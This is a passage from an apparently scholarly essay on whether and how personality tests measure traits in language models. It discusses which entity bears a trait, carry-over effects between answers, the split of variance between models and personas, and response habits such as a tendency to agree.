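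Retesting a single run is harder. Repeating the questionnaire later in the same conversation brings back the problem of memory, because the first answers are still in the text. A researcher could instead copy the conversation at, say, message 40 and generate 100 separate continuations, each with its own questionnaire. The average score estimates $E[S \mid w, h]$, where $h$ is the whole text up to message 40, including the prompt. This average might be 4.3 for the hour of jokes and 3.4 for the tax form.

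This seems to me the best case for saying that a conversation has a trait. The two conversations have different tendencies, which a researcher can measure as precisely as desired. But every continuation from message 40 shares the same tendency, so the tendency belongs to the weights together with that history. An individual run contains nothing beyond the weights and the text that could have a trait of its own.

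### Two items in separate conversations

Even if a single run had a trait, the most common way of giving the test could not detect it. The argument doesn't come from a published study but follows from how models generate answers. Suppose a researcher asks for agreement or disagreement with "I am the life of the party" (item A) and "I start conversations" (item B), each in its own fresh conversation. Neither answer is part of the text that leads to the other. Given the weights and prompts, the answers are therefore independent:

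$P(A, B \mid w, c) = P(A \mid w, c)\,P(B \mid w, c)$

Let the probability of agreement be .6 for A and .5 for B. The model then agrees with both in .6 × .5 = 30 per cent of pairs. Now suppose that the items share a conversation and A comes first. After agreeing with A, the model agrees with B with a probability of .7, and after disagreeing with A, with a probability of .2. Overall it still agrees with B half the time, since .6 × .7 + .4 × .2 = .5. The averages are the same, but the answers now go together:

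| | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | 30% | 42% |
| Agrees only with A | 30% | 18% |
| Agrees only with B | 20% | 8% |
| Agrees with neither | 20% | 32% |
| Correlation across repeats | 0 | .49 |

If the items don't correlate across repeats, there is nothing for a run-level factor to explain, however many repeats the researcher collects. When each item is asked in its own conversation, thirty answers to item A and thirty to item B come from 60 conversations, so matching the first answer to A with the first answer to B is arbitrary. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), each of 180 items had its own context, so one model's answers under one condition came from 180 conversations.

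Separately asked items can still correlate across models or prompts. Contreras reports very high internal consistency, between .930 and .974, for scales whose items never shared a conversation. Those figures describe differences among models, because a model that tends to agree with one item about deference also tends to agree with the others. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) allows the same kind of correlation across prompts. Each prompt contained one subject's answers to one questionnaire, and the model answered each item from six other questionnaires in a separate call. Because a subject's prompt was the same in all these calls, the model's answers could correlate across the 272 subjects without any answer influencing another.

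Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested models on a survey of Lithuanian employees, giving each model the profiles of 100 real respondents. They expected "decision models", which return a separate probability distribution for each item, to reproduce the correlations between items poorly because the items had no explicit shared respondent state. Of the 47 generative models, which wrote all 68 answers in one text, 33 reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any of the 14 decision models. This fits the independence argument but isn't a clean test of it, because the correlations were across profiles and the two groups of models also differed in prompt language and in whether they sampled their answers.

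The argument assumes that nothing else connects the conversations. An application that remembers past chats would break this assumption, and so would a provider that replaced the model halfway through data collection. Ordinary randomness in the service would not, as long as the fluctuations in one call are unrelated to those in another, because they then add noise without adding correlation. *CAPE* found such randomness even at temperature 0, where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three repeats for only 84 per cent of separately asked items.

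### What could connect answers in a shared conversation

When items share a conversation, the answers may correlate because the model is in some persisting state, such as playing an outgoing character, that affects them all, or because it repeats its earlier ratings. Some researchers want this carry-over. *Anamnesis* (2026), a system for simulating survey respondents, adds each question and answer to the context before the next question so that a simulated person's beliefs will be more consistent.

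Runs with the same weights and prompt are in the same state until the first answer is sampled, so a difference in extraversion can't explain why one run answers 5 to the first item and another answers 3. Any later difference in state must come from the sampled text. The first answer may put the model in a more outgoing state, which then affects the second answer. But in that case the first answer caused the trait, whereas a person's extraversion is supposed to exist before the test. A factor model could fit equally well whether an existing trait caused the answers or earlier answers influenced later ones.

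Researchers can replace earlier answers to measure how much later answers depend on them. *CAPE* did this with a 120-item personality test on models that are now quite old. The models normally chose option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", only two or three times. When the researchers falsely recorded C as the answer to every previous item, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. *CAPE* attributes the GPT models' other answers to an intrinsic personality, but those models may just have had a weaker tendency to copy. The test also can't rule out a persisting state, since a character with no strong traits would choose C too.

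Items with reversed scoring would separate the two explanations better. Suppose a researcher changes the model's earlier rating of "I don't talk a lot" to 5. Its rating of "I am the life of the party" should then rise if the model copies numbers, and fall if it has started to play a quiet character.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) replaced answers in a more controlled way, though the questions were not about personality. Armstrong asked 22 models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The first answer was fixed as Yes or No to measure its effect on the second. The two versions of each conversation differed in only that one token, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. If models mainly repeated themselves, a first Yes would nearly always make a second Yes more likely. In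 15 of the 22 models, it did so for fewer than half of the pairs.

Simple copying therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the results don't suggest a trait either. Removing a single internal direction, shared by all the topics, eliminated most of the effect in every model, and in some models it also changed the answers to questions asked alone. The models perhaps carried over something closer to a general tendency towards yes or no than to an opinion about chess. The effect also depended on the prompt. A first Yes made a second Yes more likely for 12 per cent of pairs when one version of Qwen3 4B answered as a survey respondent, and for 81 per cent when it answered as a helpful assistant. The researcher supplied the first answers, and a model's own answers might have different effects.

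Carry-over may be stronger for some kinds of behaviour than for others. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held the question fixed and varied what the model had done just before. Llama 3.1 tended to repeat earlier refusals and flattery but showed little carry-over for false statements.

Shuffling the items is another test. A state that forms early and persists should link the answers to two items about equally whether the items are adjacent or 40 apart, while the effect of copying recent answers should fade with distance. Published studies mostly address the simpler question of whether the order changes the answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini answered a 36-item survey as each of 1,144 personas. Up to 14 per cent of personas changed their answer to an item between repeats in the same order, compared with up to 32 per cent when each persona received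 a random order. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) found that shuffling made no significant difference to GPT-3.5's average Big Five scores. Stable averages don't rule out carry-over, because the items in the table above have the same averages with and without it.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 sessions in which a model was either a psychotherapy client or the subject of an ordinary interview. The questions and their order were the same throughout, but in some sessions the model could see the whole conversation, while in others each question came in a new conversation. This comparison measures the total effect of the conversation history on the answers, but any effect could come from copying, from a persisting state, or from both.

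The most informative design may be to copy a conversation after its history has formed and ask each item in a separate copy. The items then share a history but can't influence one another. If the answers to two items correlate across many different histories, something in those histories affects both answers, since the model can't have copied one answer from the other. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* did something close to this, using a subject's earlier questionnaire answers as the history. Pairs of scales for which the prompt contained directly relevant answers were not systematically closer to the human correlations than other pairs, so copying from the prompt is unlikely to explain the pattern.

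A question may change the state it is supposed to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their feelings with estimates of their internal states before and after the question. The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier state. When models were asked how they had felt while writing their last response, a one-standard-deviation difference in that state went with a difference of at most 0.11 standard deviations in the rating. The state after the question still depended somewhat on the earlier conversation.

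Separate copies would also let a researcher follow one conversation over time. Testing copies made at messages 10, 20 and 30 would show whether its extraversion had changed, and the original would continue with no trace of the test. The students who rated themselves for 90 days could not be tested this way, because they would remember filling in the form. If the score rose as the jokes accumulated, one bearer of the trait would have changed, which cannot happen to fixed weights. But if the service had switched models at message 15, only someone who accepts threads as bearers could say that one bearer had changed.

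## The view that no single entity has the trait

The same weights might score 4.3 for extraversion after an hour of jokes and 3.4 after a tax form, but the transcript of the jokes has no score until a model continues it. One response is to attribute the trait to the weights and the text together. Other responses are more radical. The trait may exist only in the differences among many models, the entity that has it may depend on what a researcher wants to know, or the answers may measure no trait at all.

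### A pairing of model and context

In the invented example of models A and B, the shy librarian prompt lowers model A's score from 3.8 to 1.7, but model B's only from 3.4 to 2.9. Model A is 0.4 points ahead of model B with the default prompt and 1.2 points behind with the librarian prompt. The two gaps would be the same if the model and the prompt made separate contributions. About 6 per cent of the variance among the four scores is due to the model, 68 per cent to the prompt and 26 per cent to the particular combination of the two. The 26 per cent is the best argument for the relational position, which attributes the trait to a pairing of model and context. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how much of the trait a model has in general.

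Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, reaches a similar pairing by asking what a chatbot's "I" refers to. If the word refers to something confined to a single conversation, that thing is a piece of text combined with a computer program. Anyone can edit the text, merge it with another transcript or let a different model continue it. If the relational position is right, each of these changes would produce a new bearer with its own level of extraversion.

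Someone who attributes the trait to the weights can reply that model A's weights determine its expected score with every prompt, just as a key's shape determines which locks it fits. The two sides accept the same expected scores and disagree only about whether 3.8 and 1.7 are the traits of two bearers or two parts of one bearer's trait. The relational position also has the same problem with causation. Changing the prompt creates a new pairing, so no pairing can become more or less extraverted, and its trait can't be a within-entity cause.

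It is also unclear how much text belongs to the context. If all of it does, each item in a 50-item questionnaire has a different context, and the trait score averages over 50 bearers. If only the system prompt counts, the context excludes the hour of jokes. A company learns little about how a chatbot will treat its customers from a score that belongs to one exact text, because no customer is likely to send that text again.

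### A pattern of differences among models

On the population-only view, if every language model except one were deleted, the remaining one would have no level of extraversion. Borsboom makes the same point about people. If everyone else died, it would no longer mean anything to say that John would have had a lower IQ score if his general intelligence had been lower. A factor model gives only the differences between his position on the latent variable and other people's. The best argument for the view is therefore that it adds nothing to what the statistical model contains.

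Suppose that 100 language models take an extraversion test and that their scores are normally distributed, with an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Model C scores 3.6, one standard deviation above the average, which puts it at the 84th percentile. Companies then release 100 new models, whose scores average 4.0 with the same standard deviation. About 84 of the old models and 16 of the new ones score below model C, so it is now at the 50th percentile, even though its weights and answers have not changed.

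Extraversion can still cause variation here, in the sense that differences in position produce differences in scores. This claim is testable because the factor model's usual predictions about correlations between items still apply. It also supports the claim that model C would have outscored fewer models if its position had been lower. Borsboom used this kind of counterfactual claim in his reply to Weinberger.

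None of this explains why model C rated "I am the life of the party" a 4. It gave the same rating at the 84th percentile and at the 50th, so its percentile rank did not affect the answer.

The population is easy to alter. AI companies and even AI agents can easily copy an agent, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about legal liability. If someone released 1,000 slightly altered copies of a dull model, model C's percentile would rise. A fixed reference group would prevent this, but researchers would have to decide which models belong in it. Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because each is a distinct trained system. Borsboom notes that the units in a factor model can be subpopulations instead of individuals, so another researcher could count each family of models once and get different percentiles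 from the same answers.

### A different bearer for each question

If a manager asks how many word processors a company has, the answer could be the number of products it has bought, the number of copies on its computers or the number running at that moment. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) use an analogy with software to propose four levels of analysis for counting language models. They object that much of the literature assumes an answer about identity without having a framework for counting.

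Shanahan argues that what a chatbot means by "I" can shift in a similar way. If a chatbot says that it is still learning and that this conversation will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because any improvement would come later, through further training. If it says that it was speaking figuratively when it called itself happy, "I" refers to something within the conversation. In that sense, it could reasonably deny having made a remark that the user saw in another window. Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to ask which use is correct, because nothing forces us to choose.

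The best argument for this pluralism is that people ask about traits for different reasons. A buyer comparing two releases wants to know about the weights, while a user whose chatbot has become irritable wants to know about one conversation. For liability, *How to Count AIs* proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Even a single questionnaire can cover both lasting habits ("I start conversations") and present states ("I feel tense right now").

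According to Loi, *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self. The last column below shows how each one applies to personality testing.

| Boundary | What falls inside it | How a researcher could retest it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers fixed by training | Use many prompts with the same weights |
| Instance | The model running in one conversation | Test copies of that conversation |
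| Collective | The instances running at the same time | Sample conversations in progress |
| Lineage | A series of related models | Test successive versions |
| Character | A recognisable set of dispositions | Test it wherever it appears, even in another model |
| Scaffolded or situated system | The model with its memory, tools and setting | Test the whole application in use |

Douglas and colleagues also tested whether models can adopt these boundaries as their own and whether this affects their behaviour. Loi points out that a model adopting a boundary doesn't show that the boundary is correct. Adoption may still matter for testing, because a preamble that tells a model what kind of thing it is could change its answers.

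### Recognising a character without identifying an individual

Loi argues that people may be able to recognise a character before anyone has settled which of these boundaries is right. A user who reads an unfamiliar reply may think "this is so Claude" without knowing which model or conversation produced it. This would be recognition without reidentification, because the user recognises a way of responding but doesn't establish that the same individual has returned. A different model could write a very Claude-like reply, and Claude could respond unusually if a user told it to.

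Nobody has yet shown that users can do this reliably. Loi proposes a test in which raters don't know who wrote each reply and researchers remove branding and familiar phrases. If the raters still agreed about replies to unfamiliar tasks, the best explanation might be that they were detecting a real set of dispositions rather than applying a learned stereotype of Claude.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that models have recognisable manners. Text classifiers fine-tuned on the output of several language models identified with very high accuracy which model had written a text. But the classifiers were trained to identify a text's source. If another model imitated Claude so well that a classifier attributed the text to Claude, the classifier would be wrong, while a rater who called the text "so Claude" could be right, because the text would have Claude's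 character whatever its source.

A trait score could likewise describe a character that appears in several models, rather than any one individual. But Loi accepts that calling a pattern in past replies a "character" only renames it unless the character supports predictions about new cases.

### How a pluralist can be wrong

A pluralist could explain away almost any result by changing which entity the test is supposed to measure. If scores change with the prompt, perhaps the test measures personas. If scores also differ between two conversations with the same persona, perhaps it measures conversations. Researchers have to name the entity that has the trait before they collect data if they want to make a claim that the data can contradict.

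Suppose researchers plan to copy the joke conversation and the tax conversation 100 times each and give every copy an extraversion questionnaire. If they attribute extraversion to the Assistant and expect it to be stable, they should predict similar averages for the two sets, perhaps within 0.2 points. If they attribute it to the conversation, they should predict a difference that reappears with fresh copies. Averages of 4.3 and 3.4 would contradict the first prediction, and the same averages from fresh copies would support the second. The 0.9-point gap would be an error in measuring the Assistant's trait but a real difference between the conversations.

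If the researchers name the weights as the bearer instead, they could average each model's scores over one set of prompts and predict that the models will rank in the same order on a second set of the same kind. Both studies test whether the named bearer has a trait that the questionnaire can measure, but not the general claim that different questions call for different bearers.

### Response habits and learned text

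The eliminative position is that the answers measure no attribute of any entity. Five of the 56 models Meyer and colleagues tested each gave one fixed answer to every statement. Suppose a model rates every statement 4. On ten statements like "I am the life of the party", it scores 4.0 for extraversion. On ten like "I don't talk a lot", it scores 2.0, because reverse scoring turns each 4 into a 2. With five of each, it scores 3.0. A researcher could make the model look outgoing, withdrawn or average just by choosing the statements.

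Most models are less extreme, but Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to a tendency to choose answers towards one end of the scale, regardless of the items' content. This is the best argument for the eliminative position, because a response habit can explain the scores without any extraversion.

Training data could also explain some of the answers. Meyer and colleagues found that the choice of test items affected models' personality profiles less than their profiles of attitudes to risk. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. A model could then answer coherently because it had learned which answers go together.

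*Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a post on the blog Programmable Mutter, restates an argument by Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi, James Evans and the post's author that we should see language models as cultural and social technologies instead of intelligent, autonomous agents. This fits the view that no single entity has the trait, since a personality score might then describe the writing a model learned from, much as a survey of a library's novels might find that most of the heroes are outgoing. However, people also learn from their culture how to behave and describe themselves, so a model could still have a tendency that came from text.

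In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a model that outputs a 5 hasn't agreed with anything, so it hasn't given a self-report.

This would rule out treating the answer as testimony, but the answer might still be an indicator, like a thermometer reading. If some internal state made a model both output more 5s and write livelier replies, the 5s could be evidence of that state even if they meant nothing as statements.

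Other philosophers reject such a strict view of models' mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our ordinary practice of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives some reason to accept these attributions, though further evidence could overturn them. It recommends more caution about consciousness. That extra caution can apply to some items on a questionnaire and not others. Starting conversations requires no feelings, but an item about feeling anxious may concern conscious experience.

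### A failed test and an absent attribute

A human questionnaire may fail to measure anything about language models even if they have traits that another test could measure. Meyer and colleagues ask whether they have found "an instrument problem or a model problem". They note that an item like "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body or a will, and they warn against concluding too early that language models have no dispositions.

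Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human Big Five items did not have sufficient content validity for language models, meaning that the items did not adequately describe what the trait would be in a model. Adapted items could reach a sufficient level, but the models' answers still failed to reproduce the five-factor structure. This counts against using the Big Five to describe how models differ, though models could still differ in ways that the Big Five don't describe.

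Kriegmair and Wulff found such differences in *Machine individuality* (2026), which uses models' ratings of words on qualities such as morality and emotional tone. They separated the ratings into what models agree on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and its distinctive reactions to particular words. For example, a model might judge "gambling" unusually harshly while rating most other words much as the others do. Across 14 sets of ratings, these distinctive reactions accounted for between 4.8 and 34.0 per cent of the variance. They also formed coherent patterns across different qualities, which is good evidence that there is something to measure in models. The patterns are not evidence of extraversion, however, and have not yet been shown to have consequences outside the ratings.

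A response habit may itself be an attribute. Meyer and colleagues found that these habits were stable within models in direction and size, especially across similar tests. A model that rates every item 4 may have no measurable extraversion, but it has a strong tendency to agree, which a suitable test could measure.

Anyone who says there is nothing to measure must specify which entities the claim covers. Meyer and colleagues treated each model in its default state as one respondent and acknowledge that what counts as an individual model is an open question. Their results could be right about the 56 models in their default state without settling whether the 406 characters that Llama 3.3 70B played differ in extraversion.

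## Where test scores vary and what structure the variation has

Suppose a researcher gives an extraversion test to two language models, each as the default Assistant and as a shy librarian, and runs every combination twice. The models keep the names A and B from earlier examples, but these invented scores are new:

| | Default Assistant | Shy librarian | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.9, 4.1 | 1.9, 2.1 | 3.0 |
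| Model B | 3.5, 3.7 | 2.3, 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Persona's average | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The variance of the eight scores, their average squared distance from the mean of 3.0, is 0.69. Both models average 3.0, so differences between models contribute nothing. The two personas average 3.8 and 2.2, each 0.8 away from 3.0, so personas contribute 0.8² = 0.64. If both models responded equally to the librarian prompt, both would average 3.8 as the Assistant and 2.2 as the librarian. Model A responds more strongly than model B, which puts every combination 0.2 away from those figures, so the interaction between model and persona contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Each score is 0.1 away from the average for its combination, so differences between runs contribute 0.1² = 0.01.

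A second researcher, who tested only the default Assistant, would have four of the same scores and a very different breakdown:

| Source of variation | Both personas | Default Assistant only |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0 (0%) | 0.04 (80%) |
| Personas | 0.64 (93%) | |
| Interaction of model and persona | 0.04 (6%) | |
| Runs | 0.01 (1%) | 0.01 (20%) |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Both researchers' results are correct. Models account for 80 per cent of the variance in one study and none in the other because the researchers sampled different entities. If only the librarian were tested, models would also account for 80 per cent, but model B would score higher. Adding a boisterous comedian would raise the share of variance due to personas, and replacing the librarian with a slightly reserved office worker would lower it.

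A variance share alone therefore doesn't show which entity has the trait. Personas should account for most of the variance if each persona has its own level of extraversion. They should also do so if the trait is a pattern of responses that belongs to the weights, since a low score for librarians would be part of each model's pattern. The same is true if nothing has the trait and both models just followed an instruction to be shy. The figures can contradict narrower claims, however. If extraversion is defined as a model's average score over equal numbers of these two prompts, models A and B are equally extraverted.

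### Published variance shares

Chang and colleagues did a similar calculation for the kindness scores of their 25 combinations of model and persona. The personas were neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. Persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variance and model for 21 per cent, which they interpret as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

Chang and colleagues calculated these figures by averaging each model's scores over the five personas. They treated the variance of the five averages as the model's share and assigned the rest to the persona. The persona share therefore includes the interaction between model and persona, and any error in the scores. In the worked example, the same method would attribute all of the variance to personas, including the part caused by model A's stronger response to the prompt. The shares also depend on which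 personas are used. Chang and colleagues wanted a variety of positive ones, and a cruel persona would probably have raised the persona share. The choice may also account for some of the model's 21 per cent, because a model that happens to do well with two of the five personas gets a higher average.

The scores came from models judging one another's replies, so the 79/21 per cent split may not hold for questionnaires. Chang and colleagues also asked eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7. Grok 4 gave itself a 7 but came sixth in the judged ranking, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight and came third.

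On a Big Five questionnaire, Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores, even though their 244 models came from 49 families. The other 97 per cent can include differences among a model's answers to different statements, or among its scores on different traits, as well as the effects of personas, prompts and chance. Suppose one model rates "I sympathise with others' feelings" 5 and "I get upset easily" 1, while another rates them 5 and 2. The difference between the models' averages accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in these four ratings, even though the models differ on the second statement, because nearly all the variance comes from the difference between ratings of the two statements. Only a breakdown by statement, trait, prompt and repeat could show how much of the 97 per cent reflects an attribute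 that a persona or a conversation might have.

Small differences between models can still be stable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports distinctive and reproducible profiles for nine models that took seven tests repeatedly in two languages. The models' Big Five scores covered only a restricted part of the human range, which fits the finding that models differ little from one another. Changing the language changed the results, so a reproducible profile may hold only for the language of the test.

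*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* reports a result that seems to contradict the 3 per cent figure. The researchers gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, and the next two for 12.0 and 6.8 per cent.

The two percentages have different denominators. The 47.1 per cent is a share of variance between models only, because each model contributed one score per questionnaire. The total that Zierahn and colleagues used also includes variation within models. The researchers who calculated the 47.1 per cent also standardised the scores, so each questionnaire had a variance of 1 however much the models differed on it. The 45 questionnaires therefore had a total variance of 45, of which the first component accounted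 for about 21.

Both results could hold for the same models. If 3 per cent of all variance lay between models and one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of that, the component would account for only 1.4 per cent of the total. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the studies used different tests and models. A dominant component means that the differences between models tend to be correlated, which could be true even if the differences were tiny.

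### Rewording the prompt and changing the model

Shares of variance don't show whether a researcher can tell two models apart from their answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined this for ten survey questions about values, such as national pride and the importance of God. They compared three kinds of spread among the answers of 12 models and combined them in a ratio:

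$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \dfrac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ comes from asking model $m$ question $q$ ten times with the same prompt and different random seeds. $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ comes from using 30 system prompts that differed in tone and in phrases like "an average person" or "a typical human being". The denominator is the spread of the 12 models' average answers to the question. When the ratio is above 1, one answer does not reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

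Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 combinations of model and question. It was above 1 in 49 of them and reached 5.56 in the worst case. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Three combinations are missing because of refusals, including Llama 3.1 8B's refusals to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion.

The count of 49 depends on adding the standard deviations for seeds and prompts directly. The usual method for independent sources of error, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a smaller total. If the standard deviations are 0.3 for seeds, 0.4 for prompts and 0.6 for models, adding gives a ratio of 0.7/0.6 = 1.17, while the usual method gives 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. But Nguyen and Ahmad underestimate chance variation for the commercial models. For example, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, so its seed variation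 was zero on every question.

Every prompt told the model that it was a human being, so the prompts differ from each other much less than the Assistant differs from the librarian. Someone who attributes traits to personas could reasonably treat most of this variation as noise. Averaging over many wordings would reduce it, though a change of tone can move all the answers in one direction. Switching to a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. Jung, Lutz and colleagues found moderate reliability in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* when they varied the items and prompts in tests of sexism, racism and morality for 17 models.

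The interaction between model and persona also raises the question of whether a persona prompt has the same effect in different models. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its stated tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted a model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they used the effects in one model to predict those in another, the squared error was typically 47 per cent lower than if they had assumed no effect.

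The models responded to personas in partly similar ways, but with large differences. In OLMo-3, the first stage of further training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of changing a persona's gender in all three kinds of task. The tasks were forced choices about opinions, decisions and social judgements, so the figures may differ for personality questionnaires. If questionnaires show a similar pattern, two models given the same prompt to play a librarian are not interchangeable respondents.

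### Response habits and desirable answers

To separate traits from the response habits that they blame for most differences between models, Meyer and colleagues use the equation

$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$

Here $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s answer to statement $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the model's trait level, $b_i$ is its response habit, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a statement like "I am the life of the party" and −1 for a reverse-scored one like "I don't talk a lot".

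On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, a model with a trait level of 4 and a habit of +0.5 has expected answers of 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 to the first statement and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 to the reverse-scored one. Half the difference between the answers is 1, the trait's distance above the midpoint. The average of the answers is 3.5, which is above the midpoint by 0.5, the size of the habit.

A stronger trait moves answers to ordinary and reverse-scored statements in opposite directions, while a stronger habit moves them in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues therefore averaged each respondent's answers to each kind of statement and correlated the two averages across respondents. If the correlation is $\rho$, the habit accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance that trait and habit produce together. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among 56 models,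 so habits accounted for 9 per cent of this variance among people and 84 per cent among models. Across all five traits, the habit's share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models. These percentages exclude noise and differences between statements, so their denominator differs from those of the earlier percentages.

Response habits can make a test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reverse-scored items. When nearly all items were scored in the same direction, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha, a common index of internal consistency, was between .85 and .96. When half the items were reverse-scored, the average correlation fell to about zero. The proportion of reverse-scored items correlated at −.95 with the models' consistency, compared with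 −.41 for people. Showing the models their earlier answers or reversing the order of the options made little difference to this pattern.

The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. The ten commercial models in the study had response habits about as strong as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as strong on extraversion and openness. Ten models are also too few to show reliably how commercial models differ from one another.

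Early results suggested that the habit was a tendency to agree. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) converted all items to the same direction, then subtracted each model's score on the reverse-scored items from its score on the others. The difference, which is twice the habit $b_i$, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency to agree than 89 per cent of the people in a very large online sample. Sühr and colleagues suggested that models might learn to agree because human raters prefer it during training. But in the later, larger sample of Meyer and colleagues, some models tended to give high answers and others low ones, which a general tendency to agree can't explain.

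Socially desirable answering differs in that it pushes answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions. A model disposed to appear conscientious, through training or otherwise, will agree with "I finish what I start" and disagree with "I leave a mess". The equation counts this pattern as trait, so even the 10 to 19 per cent that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may partly reflect socially desirable answering.

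This tendency might also help explain why the factors merge. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five Big Five scales collapsed into one, with correlations of .92 or higher. At .92, two scales share about 85 per cent of their variance. If some models present themselves more favourably than others on every trait, scores on different traits will rise and fall together across models. The shift towards desirable traits after instruction training makes this explanation plausible, but response habits may also contribute.

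The first component in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* is related both to desirability and to whether models claim an inner life. Three raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged what agreement with each of 289 statements would imply about a respondent. Models' agreement with a statement tended to correlate more positively with the component if the statement implied more inner experience (r = .23), and more negatively if it was more desirable (r = −.39). Together, the six properties the raters judged explained only 22 per cent of the differences between statements.

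When the researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about many statements. The researchers scored each model on its original answers to those statements, and the scores correlated at .86 with the first component. Some correlation was inevitable because the component comes from the same answers. But if models differ less when they describe a typical human than when they describe themselves, part of the difference between them depends on whom they are answering as. This fits the view that each model's Assistant has its own way of describing itself, and is harder to reconcile with a general tendency of the weights that affects every character equally.

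### Structure across models, personas and repeated answers

Factor analysis identifies answers that vary together across participants. Researchers have treated several things as participants. When each model is one participant, as in the studies by Meyer and colleagues and Zierahn and colleagues, the factors describe differences between models. When the participants are personas in one model, the factors describe how that model's answers change with the persona. The same questionnaire can produce different factors in the two designs.

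Serapio-García and colleagues studied how test scores vary across prompts in 18 models. Each model has 1,250 profiles, but these are far from equivalent to 1,250 independent people, because each of 50 short biographies appears in 25 profiles, with the questions presented differently each time. For each model, the researchers checked whether extraversion scores on a 300-item test correlated with extraversion scores on a separate 44-item test. They also required such same-trait correlations to exceed correlations between different traits by at least .40 on average. Larger models with instruction training did better on these checks.

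A correlation across these profiles means that prompts that raise one extraversion score tend to raise the other. This is evidence that scores on the two tests depend on something in common, but it doesn't show that the 300 items form five factors. Serapio-García and colleagues examined factor structure only in an exploratory analysis. How the questions were presented also varied, so some of the consistency could come from answer formats that moved many ratings at once.

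To test the factor structure, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item Big Five test with 100 personas, each a few short statements like "I am a vegan". No model's answers formed the five groups of items that appear in human data. GPT-4's answers partly separated ordinary from reverse-scored items, but the other two models' answers did not. Alpha was still at least .70 for every model and about .90 for GPT-4, which shows that a high alpha doesn't establish the expected structure.

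The formal tests of fit need careful reading because the five-factor model fit people's answers poorly too. On an index where .95 counts as good, the full model scored .58 for GPT-4 when it answered all the items in one conversation, and only .71 for people, who had taken a different Big Five test. The contrast was clearer when the researchers divided each trait into its three established subscales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. The average fit rose from .79 to .90 for people but fell from .78 to .55 for GPT-4. The personas may have contributed to GPT-4's poor result, since it is hard to infer how tidy or anxious someone is from knowing that they are vegan and do yoga.

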